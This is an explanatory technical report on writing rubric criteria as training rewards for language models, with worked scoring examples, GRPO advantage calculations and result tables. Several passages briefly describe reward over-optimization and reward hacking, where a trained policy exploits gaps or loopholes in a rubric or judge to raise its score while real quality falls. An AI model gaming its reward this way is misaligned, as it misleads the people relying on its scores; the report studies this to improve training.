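# Rubric rewards for training language models: how to write criteria a judge can verify

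## What a rubric reward is and where the five principles come from

A rubric reward is a method of scoring a language model's answers during training. For each prompt, a person or another model writes a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer either satisfies or does not. Each criterion has a weight, the number of points an answer gains for satisfying it, or loses if the criterion describes an error. A second language model, the judge, reads an answer and gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. The verdicts and weights combine into one number, the rubric score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the model being trained, called the policy, so that answers with high scores become more likely.

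Much therefore depends on how the criteria are worded. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, name five principles for writing them: criteria should be mutually exclusive, collectively exhaustive, atomic, objective and self-contained. The paper came out in October 2025 from Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. Criteria that follow the principles, they write, can be "verified reliably and used as dense reward signals in offline and online training". A dense reward distinguishes many degrees of success or arrives at several points in a task, whereas a sparse reward gives a single pass or fail at the end. Offline training uses answers that a model generated and a judge scored beforehand. In online training, the model being trained keeps producing new answers, which the judge scores as training proceeds.

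### Why train on a list of criteria

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for every answer. For some tasks, a simple program can compute that score by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running submitted code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it works well enough that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero learned from such rewards alone. But no program can check a plan for a chemical synthesis or a reply to a worried patient in this way. Such answers can be right in some respects and wrong in others, and two good ones may have almost no sentences in common.

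The older solution for open-ended tasks is a preference reward model. Annotators look at pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a separate model learns from these choices to give preferred answers a higher score. The policy then trains on that score. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) calls this signal opaque because it is hard to tell why one answer scored higher than another. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that these models tend to learn superficial features such as length, formatting quirks and annotator biases, and that they need many comparisons.

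The reward model's opacity matters more because its score is only a proxy for quality, and training pushes hard on it. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual result, reward over-optimization, in which the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates, so the measured reward climbs while the real quality falls. The standard remedy is to collect fresh human judgments during training and update the reward model with them, which is slow and expensive. A developer can also skip the comparisons and have a language model rate each answer from 1 to 10, which is cheaper but still produces a single number with no reasons given.

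A rubric falls between an exact check and a preference score. Gunjal and colleagues treat an exact check as a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1, where a program instead of a judge decides whether the criterion is met. Adding criteria extends the same idea to answers with many separable merits and faults. A person can then see the reasons for a score. If an answer gets 0.67, the list of verdicts shows where it lost points. However, somebody has to write a list of criteria for every prompt, and the judge can make a mistake on each one.

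Written principles that apply to every prompt have a longer history in this field than rubrics do. Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, had a model give feedback on answers according to a fixed set of general principles, called a constitution. Shan and Shao treat a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object at two levels of generality, since a constitution is written before anyone has seen the prompt and a rubric is written for that prompt. Gunjal and colleagues tried a fixed generic list in training, and it did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. They think this is because generic criteria miss what the individual prompt requires.

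### From prompt to policy update

Rezaei and colleagues pair the prompt "How can I test for the presence of carbon dioxide in a reaction?" with one criterion, which awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. The longer rubric below was invented for this report as an illustration.

| Weight | Criterion |
|---|---|
| +5 | The answer bubbles the gas through limewater. |
| +5 | The answer says that the limewater turns milky. |
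| +2 | The answer attributes the milkiness to calcium carbonate. |
| −4 | The answer claims that carbon dioxide relights a glowing splint. |

The first three lines are chemically correct. Limewater is a solution of calcium hydroxide, which reacts with carbon dioxide to form calcium carbonate, a white solid that clouds the liquid. The last line describes a mistake, because oxygen relights a glowing splint, while carbon dioxide puts it out.

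During training, the policy first writes a group of answers to this prompt. Gunjal and colleagues and Rezaei and colleagues both sampled sixteen at a time. The judge then receives the prompt, one answer and the rubric. Rezaei and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, as their judge and instructed it to mark every criterion as present or not present, with no partial credit. For the last line of the carbon dioxide rubric, "present" means that the answer contains the error.

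The rubric score is the weighted sum of the verdicts divided by the sum of the positive weights:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

In this formula $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $v_k$ is 1 if the answer satisfies the criterion and 0 if it does not. The positive weights of the carbon dioxide rubric add up to 12. An answer that satisfies only the first two criteria scores 10/12, or 0.83. An answer that satisfies all four, including the one that penalizes an error, scores (5 + 5 + 2 − 4)/12 = 8/12, or 0.67. The second answer explains the limewater test better but ranks lower because it also contains a false claim about the splint. This ordering depends on the weights the rubric's writer chose. With a penalty of 1 point instead of 4, the second answer would score 11/12 and rank higher.

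A perfect answer scores 1, but the formula also allows negative scores. An answer that only recommends the glowing splint scores −4/12, or about −0.33.

Gunjal and colleagues set up the sum differently. They divide by the sum of all the weights and phrase errors, which they call pitfalls, as things to avoid. In their style, the last line would read "the answer avoids claiming that carbon dioxide relights a glowing splint" and would be worth +4. The two answers above would score 14/16 and 12/16. The language model that wrote their rubrics labeled each criterion by importance, and the researchers assigned a number to each label by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall.

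Next comes the comparison within the group. Both teams trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that judges an answer by how it did against the other answers to the same prompt. The quantity that drives the learning is the advantage, the reward of an answer minus the mean reward of its group, divided by the standard deviation of the group:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

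The reward $R_j$ of answer $j$ is its rubric score, and $G$ is the size of the group. For a group of four answers to the carbon dioxide prompt, the mean is about 0.40 and the standard deviation about 0.45, which gives these advantages:

| What the answer contains | Points | Rubric score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limewater, turning milky | 10 | 0.83 | +0.98 |
| Limewater, turning milky, calcium carbonate, and the splint error | 8 | 0.67 | +0.61 |
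| Limewater only | 5 | 0.42 | +0.05 |
| The splint error only | −4 | −0.33 | −1.63 |

In the last step, the algorithm raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. To restrain these changes, GRPO caps how much the objective can gain from changing an answer's probability in a single update, and it penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model. The updated policy then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

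The denominator of the rubric score doesn't affect the advantages within a GRPO group. Dividing every score in the group by 12 shrinks the gaps between them and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages are the same as they would be from the raw points. Rephrasing an error as something to avoid doesn't change the advantages either, provided that the judge gives exactly opposite verdicts on the two phrasings, because it shifts every score in the group by the same amount. The denominator does matter when someone averages scores over many prompts to report how good a model is.

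A rubric gives detailed grounds for a score, but the policy is updated using only the total, so each answer has a single advantage that applies to its whole text. The second answer in the table has an advantage of +0.61, so this update makes the whole answer more probable, including its false claim. The penalty discourages the splint error only over many samples, as answers with the error keep scoring 4 points less than otherwise identical answers without it.

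Real rubrics are much longer than four lines. Rezaei and colleagues had people write two sets. Rubrics for everyday prompts average 10.4 criteria each, and those for problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics average 18. One chemistry prompt calls for an economical route from glyoxal, a simple two-carbon compound, to a particular ring-shaped molecule. Fourteen of its rubric's twenty criteria carry positive weights, totaling 51 points, for such things as a valid step to form the ring or the hazards of each stage. The other six carry penalties, the largest of which is 10 points for claiming a geometrically impossible molecular structure.

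### Where the principles come from

The word "rubric" and the basic idea come from education. A holistic rubric asks for one overall judgment of a piece of work, while an analytic rubric has the marker consider each criterion separately, which makes for better feedback. Strictly speaking, educators expect a rubric to describe several levels of quality for every criterion, often four or five, and would call a list of yes-or-no items a checklist. By that standard, most of what AI researchers call rubrics are checklists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the concept back to educational measurement and puts yes-or-no criteria in a separate category, "atomic" rubrics, where the marker decides only whether each criterion is met.

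Teachers also distinguish general rubrics, which fit a family of tasks, from task-specific ones, which list the facts the answer to one question should contain. Students can't see a task-specific rubric before they do the work, because it would give away the answers. Training doesn't have this drawback, because the judge reads the rubric and the policy gets only a score. The criteria can therefore contain as much of the correct answer as the judge needs.

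HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, brought this style of marking to the evaluation of language models on a large scale. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each with criteria that physicians wrote for it and weights between −10 and +10. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used it to test their own company's medical assistant. They give an example in which a clinician asks about a patient with hemophilia whose blood pressure keeps falling. The assistant's answer earned 7 points for mentioning fluids and lost 10 for failing to send the clinician for emergency help. It also missed two other positive criteria, worth 18 points in total, so it scored −3 out of a possible 25.

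HealthBench divides the score by the positive points only, as Rezaei and colleagues later did. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a single conversation can have a negative score, and only the average over all conversations is clipped to between 0 and 1. The unclipped score is more useful for training, because a floor at zero would give the same reward to an answer that leaves everything out and one that does harm.

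HealthBench used rubrics to test models. In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues, also at Scale AI, used rubrics of this kind as a training reward and reported gains over direct 1-to-10 ratings in medicine and science. Because physicians' time is expensive, they had language models write most of the rubrics from reference answers, with 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. They set four requirements for a good rubric. It should rest on expert knowledge, cover the various dimensions of quality, including common errors, and give more weight to the criteria that matter most. Each criterion should also be checkable in isolation, without outside context or specialist knowledge. These requirements already include coverage and self-containment, but not atomicity or a ban on overlap.

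Both appear in *Chasing the Tail*, first posted in September 2025. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues give the prompt they used to have GPT-4.1 write rubrics. Its eleven tips include all five principles, under headings such as "MECE", "Atomicity / Non-stacked" and "Self-contained". MECE stands for "mutually exclusive, collectively exhaustive", a rule Barbara Minto developed at McKinsey in the late 1960s for sorting items into groups without gaps or double counting.

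Some of the eleven tips are missing from the later list. One was that the criteria should test different types of information. Another was a rule of thumb that a model should fail about half of the criteria. A third was that "yes" should always mean a good answer, which rules out penalties like the one for the glowing splint. Rezaei and colleagues evidently did not follow this third tip, since their expert rubrics contain many penalties.

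Their own list, a month later, is thus a condensed version of advice the company was already using. Yunzhong He is an author of all three papers, and Zihao Wang worked on the later two. Their agreement is weak evidence that the advice is right, since it seems to reflect one group's habits more than three teams reaching the same conclusion independently. HealthBench also influenced the advice. The rubric-writing prompt in the appendix of Rezaei and colleagues lists five aspects of quality, from accuracy to communication, and HealthBench classifies its criteria by the same five. The prompt even mentions "patient-centeredness", which is irrelevant to an answer about limewater.

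That prompt is also where the definitions are. The main text of the paper names the principles in a single sentence about its datasets and moves on to its real subject, a method for adding criteria while training is under way. In the appendix, the prompt explains them to o3-mini, the OpenAI model that wrote machine-made rubrics for comparison with the human ones:

- A rubric is mutually exclusive if its criteria do not overlap.
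- A rubric is collectively exhaustive if its criteria together cover everything that the prompt requests.
- A criterion is atomic if it tests one idea, so that a test for both X and Y becomes two criteria, unless no reasonable answer would contain one without the other.
- A criterion is objective if it has a yes-or-no answer and leaves as little as possible to opinion.
- A criterion is self-contained if it includes enough detail for an uninformed judge to verify it without outside knowledge.

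The people and the model were both supposed to follow these principles, so comparing their rubrics cannot show what the principles contribute. No experiment in the paper compares rubrics that follow a principle with rubrics that break it. The paper's claim that the principles make criteria reliable to verify and useful as rewards therefore describes what they were designed to do, and most of the evidence for or against it has to come from other work.

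Exclusivity and exhaustiveness are properties of a whole rubric, because finding overlaps or gaps requires looking at the criteria together. A reviewer can check the other three principles one criterion at a time.

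## Mutually exclusive: criteria that do not count the same thing twice

Rubric criteria are mutually exclusive when no two of them test the same property, so that each merit or fault of an answer affects only one criterion. The term has a different meaning in logic, where two statements are mutually exclusive if they cannot both be true. The positive criteria of a rubric can't be exclusive in that sense, because a good answer has to satisfy all of them. For example, an answer that includes bubbling the gas through limewater should also say that the limewater turns milky.

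Most guidance says this more plainly. Northeastern University's *Designing Effective Rubrics*, written for teachers, lists overlapping criteria as a common pitfall. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that "the same error from a model shouldn't be punished multiple times". *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models understand Saudi dialect, bans overlap so that the total score counts nothing twice.

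### What one duplicate does to the score

The carbon dioxide rubric gives 5 of its 12 positive points for the milkiness. Suppose two answers describe bubbling the gas through limewater, but only the first mentions that it turns milky. The omission lowers the second answer's score by 5/12, or 0.42. If the rubric's writer adds another 5-point criterion, "The answer describes the limewater going cloudy," the positive weights add up to 17, and the same omission lowers the score by 10/17, or 0.59.

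The other criteria also lose influence. The explanation involving calcium carbonate falls from 0.17 of the score to 0.12, and the penalty for the splint error from 0.33 to 0.24. The two overlapping criteria have the same effect as a single criterion with a weight of 10, as long as the judge gives the same verdict on both wordings. Overlap therefore adds weight that the writer didn't intend. A writer who thinks the observation deserves 10 points should give one criterion 10 points, so that a reviewer can see the weight and object.

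The denominator cancels out in GRPO, so training responds to the raw points. These are the four answers from the previous section, scored with and without the duplicate:

| What the answer contains | Points | Advantage | Points with duplicate | Advantage with duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limewater, turning milky | 10 | +0.98 | 15 | +1.03 |
| Limewater, turning milky, calcium carbonate, and the splint error | 8 | +0.61 | 13 | +0.77 |
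| Limewater only | 5 | +0.05 | 5 | −0.30 |
| The splint error only | −4 | −1.63 | −4 | −1.50 |

The answer that mentions only limewater goes from slightly encouraged to discouraged, and the second answer is encouraged more strongly despite its false claim about the splint. A duplicate can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a third answer says that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky, but makes the splint error and never tells the reader to bubble the gas through. Without the duplicate, it scores 1 point, and the answer that mentions only limewater scores 5. With the duplicate, the third answer scores 6 and ranks higher.

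A second wording of the same criterion can average out the judge's mistakes only if the judge doesn't make the same mistake on both.

### Kinds of overlap

A useful test for any pair of criteria is whether a reasonable answer could satisfy one and fail the other. No reasonable answer could satisfy "turns milky" and fail "goes cloudy", or the reverse, so one of them should be removed.

Often, meeting one criterion guarantees meeting another, but not the reverse. An answer that attributes the milkiness to calcium carbonate has also said that the limewater turns milky, but an answer can report the milkiness without explaining it. The second and third lines of the carbon dioxide rubric therefore overlap, yet deleting either would lose information. Together they give 0 points for neither, 5 for the observation, and 7 for the observation with its explanation. I think this kind of overlap is defensible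 if the weights are right.

The harder step should carry only the extra credit it deserves. A writer who values the full explanation at 7 points but gives the third line a weight of 7 awards 12 in total.

One-way overlap does harm when the writer hasn't noticed it. Zhang and colleagues present a rubric for a patient whose likely diagnosis is cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes. It gives 3 points for naming the disease, 3 for stating that this disease is an emergency, 2 for linking the patient's chills to sepsis caused by the disease, and 3 for avoiding an incorrect primary diagnosis. An answer that settles on another disease will probably fail all four criteria and lose 11 of the 27 points for one mistake. GPT-4.1 wrote this rubric despite being instructed not to punish an error repeatedly. An earlier version of the emergency criterion checked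 only whether the answer "states it is a medical emergency". Naming the disease makes the criterion more self-contained but also ties it to the diagnosis, so making criteria self-contained can conflict with keeping them mutually exclusive.

The same rubric gives points for the right diagnosis and separate points for not giving a wrong one, which in effect penalizes wrong diagnoses. The right disease earns 6 points, no diagnosis earns 3 and a wrong diagnosis earns 0. With the first criterion alone, no diagnosis and a wrong diagnosis would score the same. A penalty for failing to name the right disease would not separate them, because it would apply to exactly the answers that already miss the reward. It would only widen the gap between those answers and correct ones.

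Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues deliberately build such pairs into their benchmark. Native speakers write the positive criteria from the correct answer before anyone sees a model's response, and scorers then deduct points for errors in the response. One prompt uses a phrase of thanks that literally means "may God whiten your face". A model that explains it as a remark about skin color would miss the points for the correct meaning and could also be penalized for the error. They accept this overlap because they consider a fabricated answer misleading, which is worse than unhelpful. That is reasonable as long as whoever sets the penalty accounts for the positive points already lost.

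### Merging duplicates with a model

Telling writers to avoid overlap is the simplest remedy, but the diagnosis rubric shows how easily a model can break that instruction. Rezaei and colleagues add a cleaning step. They generate new criteria during training by comparing eight pairs of answers to the same prompt, and several pairs may reveal the same difference. They then prompt a language model to merge similar candidates, keep the clearest wording and "aggregate weights". The prompt's example is two similar criteria with weights of 3 and 4.

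Whether merging the two criteria removes the double count depends on how the model combines their weights. If it adds them, the merged criterion is worth 7, the same as the two were worth before, so the rubric is shorter but the scores don't change. If it keeps the larger weight, 4, the double count disappears.

When criteria are merged, keeping the largest weight or assigning a new one is safer than adding the weights. A difference that turns up in many pairs might matter more, but its frequency only measures how often the answers differ in that respect. A trivial pattern that the policy has just learned could appear in most of the pairs. Five appearances at 3 points each would add up to 15, while weights in the human expert rubrics stop at 10. Rezaei and colleagues do not test the merging step separately.

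The step merges the new criteria with one another, but the algorithm then adds them to the human rubric without comparing the two lists. The only safeguard against overlap is an earlier instruction to propose criteria that the existing rubric does not cover. This failed in the glyoxal example, where the human rubric gives 5 points for starting from glyoxal and the new list gives 4 more for the same thing, with an exception for a well-justified alternative. The lists also overlap on hazards, alternative routes and chemical names.

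The thirteen new criteria add 43 points to the original 51. The human expert gave 5 points each to starting from glyoxal and to a valid step that forms a diene, a molecule with two double bonds. The diene step is still worth 5, but starting from glyoxal is now worth 9. Starting from glyoxal takes no chemical insight, because the prompt names it.

### Filtering and reweighting

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents Recursive Rubric Decomposition, a method that filters out redundant criteria and weights the rest to account for correlation between them. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample answers, then proposes criteria. Whenever more than two of the answers satisfy a criterion, the model writes two narrower ones to replace or supplement it.

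Splitting criteria this way easily creates overlap, so a language model checks each new criterion against the existing ones. It rejects any that has the same intent as an existing criterion, is a subset or superset of one, or has at least 70% of its meaning covered already. The model compares meaning, so "be concise" and "avoid unnecessary verbosity" count as overlapping. The 70% is the model's impression, since nobody has a way to measure it. The rule makes no exception for ladders, in which each criterion is a harder version of the one before, so it could reject a harder step because it narrows an easier one.

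A separate check rejects criteria that are mutually exclusive in the logical sense, such as one that requires something and another that forbids it. Another filter discards criteria that favor a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. The process stops after fifteen rejections. In one test, the average rubric had by then grown from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

Some overlap remains even after filtering. One user asked for a sales email about website speed, "as short as possible", and the final rubric has thirty criteria. Two of them reward the claim that speed improves search rankings and therefore revenue, and another two reward tailoring the email to the recipient's line of business. The prompt for writing these criteria repeats most of the tips from Zhang and colleagues, including the one on overlap, so neither the instruction nor the filter prevented these duplicates.

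The weights are meant to deal with what remains. Shen and colleagues treat each criterion as an imperfect vote on which of two answers is better. In their simplest case, all $m$ criteria are equally informative and equally weighted, and the errors of any two have the same correlation $\rho$. The probability that the total picks the wrong answer is then at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{m\,\mu^2}{2\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}\right)$$

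where $\mu$ measures how strongly a criterion points toward the better answer and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its errors. Correlation thus reduces $m$ criteria to the equivalent of $m/[1+(m-1)\rho]$ independent ones. Twenty criteria with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 4.2 independent criteria, and with a correlation of 0.5 only 1.9. However many the writer adds, the equivalent number never exceeds $1/\rho$. This is a bound under idealized assumptions, so it doesn't predict actual error rates, but it explains why a longer rubric may be hardly any better.

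To compensate, Shen and colleagues compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the criteria's scores, which measures how the scores vary together, and set the weights in proportion to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. They call these whitened uniform weights. Suppose two criteria have correlation $r$, a third is uncorrelated with both, and all three have a variance of 1. The formula then gives each of the pair a weight of $1/\sqrt{1+r}$ and the third a weight of 1. At $r = 0.9$ the pair has a combined weight of 1.45. Equal weights would give it 2, so whitening removes a little over half of the excess over a single criterion's weight. Dividing by $1+r$ instead would bring the pair down to 1.05. Near-duplicates still need to be filtered out when whitened weights are used.

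The formula also does not account for importance, so a minor formatting criterion that is uncorrelated with the others keeps its full weight beside a criterion about a medical emergency. Shen and colleagues recommend the formula only where no single criterion dominates. Their theory concerns correlated errors, but they estimate $\Sigma$ without knowing which answers are better, so two criteria that agree because both are right may also lose weight.

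They compared three weighting schemes on rubrics from their method. They measured how often a judge picks the better of two answers on JudgeBench, which has 350 difficult pairs, and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has about 10,200 human preferences. They used BiGGen Bench and the hard portion of HealthBench to score small models trained with the rubrics as rewards. All figures are percentages.

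| Test | Equal weights | Weights from a language model | Whitened weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, GPT-4o judge | 70.0 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| JudgeBench, Llama 3.1 405B judge | 61.1 | 63.5 | 64.8 |
| PPE, GPT-4o judge | 71.2 | 72.6 | 73.7 |
| PPE, Llama 3.1 405B judge | 68.2 | 69.7 | 70.9 |
| BiGGen Bench, Qwen3-4B | 81.3 | 80.6 | 82.8 |
| BiGGen Bench, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6 | 68.0 | 71.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-4B | 60.1 | 60.9 | 61.7 |
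| HealthBench-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 47.6 | 48.5 | 49.3 |

Whitened weights score highest in every row, beating equal weights by 1.5 to 3.7 points. Their lead over weights from a language model is often much smaller. With GPT-4o on JudgeBench, it is 0.9 points, or three pairs out of 350. That whitened weights lead in all eight comparisons is better evidence for them than any single gap.

Shen and colleagues' test of the stopping rule gives more direct evidence about overlap. When they let the process run until twenty rejections instead of fifteen, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell by 3.7 points with equal weights and by 5.3 with weights assigned by a language model, but by only 0.2 with whitened weights. They attribute the difference to correlated criteria that accumulate in longer runs. That fits the theory, but accuracy with equal weights also dipped at ten rejections, so some of the change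 may be noise.

Other choices affected accuracy more. GPT-4o scored 55.6% on JudgeBench without a rubric, 42.9% with rubrics that a model wrote from the prompt alone, and 66.8% with rubrics that the model wrote after also seeing sample answers. With whitened weights, taking the sample answers from a small Llama model instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro cut accuracy from 73.3% to 60.3%. No experiment removes only the redundancy filter, so its own contribution is unknown, and the evidence for correcting overlap comes from the weights.

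## Collectively exhaustive: covering everything that makes an answer good

A rubric is collectively exhaustive when every merit or fault that should affect the score has a criterion. Gaps are harder to find than overlaps because a reviewer can spot two similar criteria by reading the rubric, but has to know what a good answer contains to notice that a criterion is missing.

How much a writer has to cover depends on what "everything" means. Rezaei and colleagues told o3-mini that "all requests of the prompt should be covered". The carbon dioxide question contains one request, for a test, so a rubric that only checks for the limewater test is exhaustive by this standard. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for criteria that include every element of a perfect response, including supporting details and reasoning that the prompt never mentions. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding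 and Enrichment* (2026) sets a standard between these two. It defines a defect called "Missing Criteria", which applies when the prompt implies a checkable must-have and no criterion lets a grader evaluate it.

None of these definitions covers errors in much detail, and most of the difficulty is in listing them. In the glyoxal rubric, for example, someone who had never studied chemistry could have written the criteria for the starting material, the product, the hazards and the cost, because the prompt mentions all of them. But 33 of the rubric's 35 penalty points are for chemical mistakes, such as forming a six-membered ring from too few carbon atoms, and only a chemist would think to list those. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional questions, includes a similar penalty for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code when it is irrelevant to the prompt.

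No list of penalties can cover every way an answer can go wrong. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) therefore separates coverage of the specified requirements from the quality of everything the answer contains. A list of things to include measures recall, the share of the required content that an answer supplies. Precision is the share of the answer's content that belongs there, and a rubric measures it only for faults its writer foresaw. When a model was trained on recall alone in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three judges rated its answers as more complete than before but worse on every other dimension.

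### What a missing criterion can do to training

Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical argument for coverage, which they call Proposition 1. They suppose that the true quality $U$ of an answer is a weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts on some complete set of criteria. The rubric contains part of this set, $E$ for explicit, and lacks the rest, $I$ for implicit. The reward $R$ adds up only the explicit part:

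$$U = \sum_{k \in E} w_k f_k + \sum_{k \in I} w_k f_k, \qquad R = \sum_{k \in E} w_k f_k$$

Here $f_k$ is the verdict on criterion $k$. Training follows the policy gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the expected reward increases fastest. Let $g_U$ be the gradient for the true quality and $g_R$ the gradient for the rubric's reward. The proposition limits the distance between them:

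$$\|g_U - g_R\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\cdot\;\sum_{k \in I} |w_k|$$

The square root depends on the policy $\pi_\theta$, not the rubric, so it is constant for a given policy. The other factor is the total weight of the missing criteria, counting penalties as positive.

The proof is short. A policy gradient is an average over answers, in which each answer contributes its reward times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the direction that makes that answer more probable. Subtracting one gradient from the other leaves the same average with $U - R$ in place of the reward, and $U - R$ is the part of the quality that the rubric misses. The directions themselves average to zero, because probabilities always add up to 1 and a model cannot make all its answers more likely at once. Subtracting a constant from $U - R$ therefore changes nothing, and the proof subtracts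 its mean. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the average of a product by the typical size of each factor, which gives the square root times the standard deviation of $U - R$. Since every verdict is 0 or 1, $U - R$ can never exceed the total missing weight in size, and neither can its standard deviation. (The appendix writes the last steps with equals signs, but they are inequalities.)

The carbon dioxide rubric shows what the missing weight can do. Suppose its four lines are the complete set of criteria, and the writer forgot the 4-point penalty for the splint error:

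| What the answer contains | Points | Advantage | Points without the penalty | Advantage without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limewater, turning milky | 10 | +0.98 | 10 | +0.70 |
| Limewater, turning milky, calcium carbonate, and the splint error | 8 | +0.61 | 12 | +1.13 |
| Limewater only | 5 | +0.05 | 5 | −0.38 |
| The splint error only | −4 | −1.63 | 0 | −1.45 |

The answer with the false claim is now the one that training encourages most. But if the writer had also forgotten a 10-point criterion requiring an answer in English, and all four answers were in English, the bound would rise by another 10 points' worth without any of the advantages changing. The effect of missing criteria on the advantages depends on how much their scores vary between answers. The standard deviation in the proof measures this variation, but the final formula leaves it out.

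The result also assumes that the explicit criteria already have the right weights, that the judge makes no mistakes, and that quality is a plain sum, so no single fault can cancel the value of everything else in an answer. That last assumption fails for a medical answer with nine good suggestions and one fatal dose. The proposition also covers only raw points and a plain policy gradient, while the experiments use GRPO, which rescales rewards and caps updates.

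Lowering an upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee an improvement. For example, a rubric might lack a 3-point reward for safety precautions and a 3-point penalty for padding. If the policy's long answers contain both safety precautions and padding, and its short answers contain neither, the two omissions cancel out and the gradient is correct. Adding only the reward halves the missing weight, but every long answer now gets 3 points too many.

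The proposition also doesn't cover adding a criterion that doesn't belong in the complete set. The same proof extends to this case, with the weight of the wrong criterion added to the bound, so a bad addition can undo a good one. Rezaei and colleagues' example has this problem. It compares two answers that both earn full marks for the milky limewater. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other that calcium carbonate dissolves slightly in acid. Rezaei and colleagues consider the first remark a merit missing from the rubric and the second irrelevant. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion rewarding the first remark would teach the model something false. The second is closer to useful advice, because the milkiness disappears if you bubble too much carbon dioxide through.

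### Adding criteria while the model trains

Writers cannot foresee every merit and fault, so Rezaei and colleagues look for missing criteria in the answers themselves. Their method, OnlineRubrics, starts from an existing rubric and repeats these steps for each prompt:

1. The current policy writes a set of answers, and a control policy writes another set. The control is either the model as it was before training or the policy from the previous step.
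2. The extractor, o3-mini, receives the prompt, the existing rubric and one answer from each policy. It lists differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into criteria with positive whole-number weights. It does this for eight pairs.
3. A language model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The training program adds these to the original rubric, and the judge marks the policy's answers on the extended list.
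5. GRPO computes the advantages and updates the policy.

The list of new criteria starts empty for each prompt at each step, so no criterion carries over. The extractor is instructed to look for answers that exploit loopholes in the rubric and for language switches that might confuse the judge. All new weights are positive, so the extractor has to phrase a fault as something to avoid.

The instructions also forbid it to use its own knowledge, so each new criterion must come from something in one of the two answers. This is a sensible guard against invented requirements, but the method will miss any gap that neither policy's answers reveal, such as a hazard that neither ever mentions.

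Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, for three passes over the data with sixteen answers per prompt. They trained one set of models on 1,500 everyday prompts and another on 1,864 expert problems. The baselines included a plain 1-to-10 rating, rubrics that o3-mini wrote in advance, and human rubrics alone. Two more baselines extended the human rubrics, one with a fixed list of universal requirements and the other with criteria that o3-mini extracted from single answers instead of pairs.

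These are the results for the everyday prompts, in percent:

| Training reward | Rubric score | Win rate | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 39.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| 1-to-10 rating | 58.8 | 51.3 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Model-written rubrics | 58.8 | 52.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
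| Human, plus universal requirements | 59.4 | 59.1 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Human, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 64.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| OnlineRubrics, starting model as control | 62.7 | 67.6 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control | 63.2 | 68.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The rubric score comes from 487 held-out prompts with human-written rubrics. The win rate is the share of these prompts on which Gemini 2.5 Pro picks the trained model's answer over the starting model's in both orders of presentation. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are public benchmarks in which a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval corrects for judges' bias toward long answers.

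For the expert problems, the public benchmarks are GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems:

| Training reward | Rubric score | Win rate | GPQA-Diamond | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.6 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 79.2 |
| 1-to-10 rating | 36.7 | 44.0 | 34.5 | 79.1 |
| Model-written rubrics | 37.1 | 46.4 | 36.6 | 79.2 |
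| Human-written rubrics | 39.2 | 51.8 | 36.2 | 79.9 |
| Human, plus universal requirements | 39.7 | 53.3 | 36.6 | 80.1 |
| Human, plus criteria from single answers | 40.9 | 57.1 | 33.6 | 78.3 |
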